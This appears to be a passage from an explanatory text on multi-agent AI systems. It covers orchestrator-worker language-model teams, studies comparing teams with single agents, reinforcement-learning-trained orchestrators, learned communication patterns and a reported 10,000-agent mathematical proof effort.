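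Hammond and colleagues consider a single AI that acts for several people. This replaces the problem of getting agents to cooperate with the problem of respecting everyone's preferences, which they call far from straightforward. They mention a recent finding that the standard way of training language models on many people's preferences amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, which scores each option by how many alternatives voters rank below it. Developers who train a model this way have adopted a rule for combining people's preferences, perhaps without meaning to. Hammond and colleagues also cite researchers who doubt that a system should aim to combine preferences at all.

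People outside the arrangement may also lose. If competing shops let one controller set their prices to maximise their joint profit, they form a cartel. Even separate programs can have a similar effect. Hammond and colleagues report that after German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. Dafoe and colleagues warn that better cooperation within a group can harm those it excludes, although they expect that improving everyone's ability to cooperate would usually do more good than harm. Hammond and colleagues also list benefits of keeping many separate agents, such as greater robustness and a wider spread of the gains from AI.

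Owners can sometimes get the benefit of joint control without giving up control of their own agents. Suppose fleet 1 signs an enforceable contract to restrain if and only if fleet 2 restrains. Fleet 2 now earns 3 by restraining and 1 by overfishing, so it restrains, and both fleets earn as much as they would under a fair controller. This works only if someone can observe what fleet 2 does and hold fleet 1 to its promise.

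## Teams of language-model agents under one orchestrator

When one company runs many copies of a language model on one task, every copy works for the same owner, so nobody has to weigh one agent's goals against another's. Many such teams have an orchestrator, a language model that divides the task among other model instances, called workers, and combines their results. The orchestrator has the role of a central controller, but it decides much less of what the team does than a central controller would.

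### Instructions instead of actions

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If it has 100,000 tokens to choose from, there are $100{,}000^{100} = 10^{500}$ possible replies of 100 tokens, and $10^{1000}$ possible pairs of replies from two workers. An orchestrator cannot list the joint actions of even two workers, let alone store a value for each.

The orchestrator chooses subtasks and leaves the details to the workers. It may tell one worker to list the directors of ten companies, and the worker decides which pages to open and what to write. The coordinator described by Nayyar and colleagues similarly prescribes rules instead of actions. But it can calculate what an agent will do under each rule, while an orchestrator can only guess how a worker will carry out an instruction.

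The orchestrator also lacks the pooled information that central control assumes, because it reads the workers' reports but not everything the workers read. For the orchestrator, the workers are part of a partially observable environment, where its instructions are actions and their reports are observations.

### Divide, dispatch, collect, combine

A well-known example is the research system that Anthropic built around its Claude models and described in Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). Such a system works in rounds:

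1. The orchestrator reads the question, makes a plan and divides the work.
2. It starts several workers and gives each its own instructions.
3. The workers search at the same time, and the orchestrator collects their reports.
4. It combines the reports, then either answers or starts another round.

One of Anthropic's test questions asked for the board members of all the information technology companies in the S&P 500 share index. If there were 70 companies and finding each board meant reading 5,000 tokens, a single agent would have to read 350,000 tokens. The orchestrator could hold only 200,000 at once, and Willison notes in *Anthropic* (2025), a blog post about the system, that it saves its plan to avoid losing it when it passes that limit. Seven workers would each read 50,000 tokens, and if each sent back a list of 1,000 tokens, the orchestrator would have only 7,000 to read.

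In Anthropic's internal tests, a team led by Claude Opus 4 scored 90.2% higher than a single Claude Opus 4. According to ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System*, the team used about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. A single research agent also uses more tokens than a chat, so the team used less than fifteen times as many as the agent it beat. Still, the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of dividing the work from the benefit of doing more of it.

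The orchestrator's context window eventually limits the size of the team. Two hundred reports of 1,000 tokens each fill a 200,000-token window and leave no room for the plan. A larger team must write shorter reports or add a layer of intermediate agents that summarise the reports for the orchestrator.

Summaries can also omit details the orchestrator needs. For example, the orchestrator cannot work out which companies share a director if the workers report only how many directors each company has. No worker could have known which names to keep without seeing the other workers' lists.

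The orchestrator also has to wait for its slowest worker. If three subtasks take 2, 3 and 10 minutes, and the orchestrator needs a minute to divide the work and another to combine the results, the team takes 12 minutes, compared with 17 if the subtasks are done one after another. Adding workers won't shorten this unless one of them can take over part of the ten-minute subtask. An orchestrator can also misjudge how many workers it needs. Early versions of Anthropic's system started as many as 50 for simple questions.

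### Comparing teams with single agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran the broadest comparison described here. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, with the same tools and prompts throughout. One model was no longer available for two of the sets, which left 260 combinations of model, task set and type of team.

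They compared a single agent with four types of team. In an independent team, the agents work alone and a program joins their answers together. A centralised team has an orchestrator, and a decentralised one debates in rounds until it reaches a consensus. The hybrid type has an orchestrator but also lets workers talk to each other. The table shows how the first three changed the average success rate, relative to the single agent's:

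| Task | One agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

On the sixth set, command-line tasks, the independent teams gained 1.7% and the centralised teams lost 19.2%. Overall, the average change was −0.3%.

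The records of individual runs show why these two tasks were the extremes. In financial analysis, one worker can look at news and regulation, another at company filings and a third at operations, and none of them needs the others' results to start. To craft a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts the wall. The centralised team assigned the recipe to one worker and the inventory, which every agent could already see, to another. Only the third worker did anything necessary.

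The losses of independent teams are weak evidence about running agents in parallel in general. The program that joined their answers did not compare them or take a vote, so one agent's mistake went straight into the result. Kim and colleagues chose this design to isolate the effect of communication.

They also report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the agents' records, rather than how often teams fail. Independent teams failed in 63.0% of tasks on average, 1.18 times the single-agent rate of 53.4%. Centralised teams failed in 53.7%, or 1.01 times the single-agent rate. An orchestrator did catch some mistakes, as agents working under one left out earlier information in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents.

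The budgets may not have been equal. Kim and colleagues write that every system had the same total number of reasoning tokens, but they report 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for a single agent and 21.5 for a centralised team. Since the success rates were nearly equal, the team must have used about three times as many tokens. If so, part of the gain in financial analysis may come from extra computation, and the losses elsewhere look worse.

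### When another agent stops helping

Kim and colleagues' best-supported finding is that teams help less when a single agent already does well. They estimate that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. This rule is rough, because debating teams gained on office tasks, where a single agent succeeded 62.9% of the time, and orchestrated teams did worse than a single agent on command-line tasks, where it succeeded 34.4% of the time. Today's models are much stronger than the ones in the study, the best of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. By this rule, teams would now help less on the same tasks but could still help on harder ones.

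A formula fitted to the results correctly predicted the best type of team in 87% of cases left out of the fitting. Those cases came from the same six task sets, and the formula predicted success poorly on a new set. Measurements of coordination, such as the number of messages, added little. A formula with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36.0% of the variation in success, compared with 37.3% for the full version with 20 parameters.

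The right size for a team is also uncertain. A single agent took 7.2 turns per task on average, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. Kim and colleagues extrapolate from such figures to 157 turns for ten agents, and argue that in teams of more than three or four, a fixed budget leaves each agent too little for reasoning. But in their own test with up to nine agents, teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, which fits that limit poorly.

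*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), which had teams of agents build applications, found that the number of tokens per agent was lowest with about eight agents. Beyond that size, adding an agent increases the number of tokens the others use. A smaller team can still use fewer tokens in total. If eight agents use 100,000 tokens each and four use 120,000 each, the team of four uses 320,000 fewer.

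A weak orchestrator may hurt a team less than weak workers do. Kim and colleagues tested this on web research with models from three companies, mixing strong and weak models from the same company in each team. For all three companies, teams with strong workers and a weak orchestrator did better than teams with weak workers and a strong orchestrator. This makes sense if most of the difficult decisions occur inside the subtasks. But web research is only one kind of task, and an orchestrator that divides the work badly could waste good workers.

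### One agent with the whole context

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) argues that many reported gains from teams come from extra computation. Tran and Kiela gave single agents and teams the same number of thinking tokens, which make up the text a model writes for itself before it answers. The questions required linking several facts, as in "Where was the founder of this company born?" With models from three families, single agents matched or outperformed the teams.

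Their theoretical argument uses the data processing inequality. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything that a single agent would have in its context, and $M$ the messages that workers write after reading parts of $C$. Then

$$I(Y;M) \le I(Y;C),$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. Messages made from a text can't reveal more about the answer than the text itself. An agent that reads the founder's name in one document and the birthplace in another can link them directly, while a team has to pass the name on.

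The inequality assumes that the agent makes perfect use of its context, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up when it doesn't, or when the teams are allowed more computation. Models do tend to overlook things in very long texts. The argument also assumes a fixed body of text, whereas Anthropic's worker agents found new pages and together could read more than one agent could hold in its context. So the case for one agent is strongest when all the evidence fits comfortably into one context and each step depends on the last.

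Some tasks divide much more easily than others. To find one sentence in a million tokens, ten agents can read 100,000 each, and the one that finds it reports it. But if that sentence names a second one to look up, which names a third, and so on for 20 steps, the team must take the steps in order. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues analyze both kinds of task mathematically, as well as the task of tracking a changing state, and derive how many agents each requires.

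Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* accepts that teams bring large gains only when subtasks need little shared context. It expects most economically relevant tasks to meet this condition, but calls the actual share an open problem. Kim and colleagues' results don't establish the share either, because their six sets of test tasks are not a representative sample of tasks in the economy.

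### Training the orchestrator

Most orchestrators follow written instructions about when to start workers. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, instead used reinforcement learning to train an orchestrator for its model Kimi K2.5. Creating a worker is one of the actions this orchestrator can take. Moonshot reports that it uses up to 100 workers and 1,500 coordinated steps on a task. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, calls Kimi K2.5 the most openly documented industrial case it found.

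It is hard to decide which agent deserves the reward. If the final answer is wrong, the orchestrator may have divided the task badly, or one worker out of 100 may have misread a page. Moonshot avoids part of this problem by training only the orchestrator and keeping the workers fixed, so the orchestrator's environment doesn't shift as it does for agents that learn side by side. A good plan can still receive no reward because a worker made a mistake, but over many attempts better plans get more reward on average. But fixed workers don't learn to write the reports this orchestrator needs.

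The reward has three parts:

$$r = r_{\text{perf}} + \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}}.$$

The first part rewards the quality of the final result. The second rewards starting workers, because an orchestrator that can't yet divide a task well may otherwise learn to do everything itself. That bonus alone would encourage it to start workers for no reason, so the third part rewards subtasks that workers complete. The weights on the second and third parts, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, shrink to zero during training, which leaves only the reward for the final result.

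Moonshot also limits the number of critical steps, which count only the longest-running worker in each round:

$$\sum_t \Big( S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)} \Big).$$

Here $S_{\text{main}}^{(t)}$ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in round $t$, and $S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}$ is the number worker $i$ takes. If the orchestrator takes 2 steps and three workers take 10, 12 and 30, the round counts as 2 + 30 = 32 steps. Adding ten workers with trivial tasks would leave the count at 32. Splitting the longest task into two 15-step tasks would reduce it to 17, so under a tight limit the orchestrator has to divide the work in ways that save time.

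Moonshot has not published enough about its data and training for others to repeat the work or to tell how much each part of the reward contributes. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test by another group, suggests that running many workers is easier to learn than saving time with them. It measured how many workers each orchestrator kept running on average, and how much faster the work finished than it would have in sequence. Kimi K2.5 ran the most workers at once, but its speed-up was no greater than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer.

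### Learning who talks to whom

Agents can also exchange messages directly, without an orchestrator, but large groups may then fail to agree. In a game that Thomson Reuters describes, each agent sees a small part of a flag, and the group has to name the country. A group of 16 agents recognised the French flag, but a group of 64 split between France and Peru, and neither side changed its answer. An orchestrator could have resolved the disagreement by collecting all 64 descriptions, provided they mentioned the right colours.

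Another remedy is to train the pattern of communication. *Learning Who Talks to Whom* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents ACTS, a system in which three agents with different roles work on a question over several rounds. In each round, every agent picks a communication mode, such as staying silent, sending to everyone, or receiving only from the agents that look most relevant. With six modes, the team has $6^3 = 216$ joint choices, as many as the three apple-collecting robots have, although the messages themselves can still be any text.

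ACTS trains these choices centrally, and each agent makes its own after training. It combines the agents' values much as QMIX does, but its weights depend partly on which agents are currently communicating with which. The reward is the task score minus a penalty for tokens used. Training doesn't change the language models.

The table gives average accuracy over nine sets of questions on programming, mathematics and general knowledge. Agent Q-Mix is an earlier system that also learns when agents should communicate:

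| Language model | One direct answer | Agent Q-Mix | ACTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 57.8% | 71.8% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.8% | 63.2% | 69.4% |

ACTS also used about 15% fewer tokens than Agent Q-Mix with the first model and 14% fewer with the second. With GPT-OSS-120B, its lead on each of three mathematics competitions is only one problem out of 30. Its large lead over a single direct answer does not prove that three agents beat one. Tran and Kiela's objection applies here, because one agent with the team's token budget could have thought for longer or checked its work.

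### Ten thousand agents

These experiments are small compared with the largest team described in public. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that roughly 10,000 agents worked on it for about 88 hours.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) partly describes how the agents were organised. They worked in groups and could message only agents in their own group. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once. Staff gave the groups different versions of the problem, asking some for a proof and others for a disproof. When a group of nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without friction, staff moved agents over from other problems and gave them that solution. Later,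 staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to gather the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on.

People and Codex thus did some of an orchestrator's work, at least between groups. OpenAI's account does not mention a lead agent or separate roles inside the winning group. It also does not explain how the agents divided the problem or who received each message. That group may have had one orchestrator, several layers of them, or none.

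According to the published totals, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens while solving the problem, or roughly one message for every 48,000 tokens. If 10,000 agents shared the work equally, each sent roughly 270 messages, or three an hour. Those agents form about 50 million pairs, so if each message went to one recipient, at most about 5% of the pairs exchanged one. The agents must have worked alone most of the time or relied on messages that many could read.

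OpenAI's representatives estimated that a similar effort would cost a customer $15 million. This matches Willison's (2026) calculation for the 300 billion tokens that OpenAI used on all the problems it tried. At the same price per token, the Navier–Stokes part would cost $6.5 million. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* quotes an OpenAI researcher's estimate of several million dollars for the computation.

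OpenAI doesn't report a run with fewer agents and the same total number of tokens, so we can't tell whether 10,000 agents did better than 100 would have done by working for longer. But a team can fit far more work into the same time than one agent can. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours do as many hours of work as one agent would in about 100 years.
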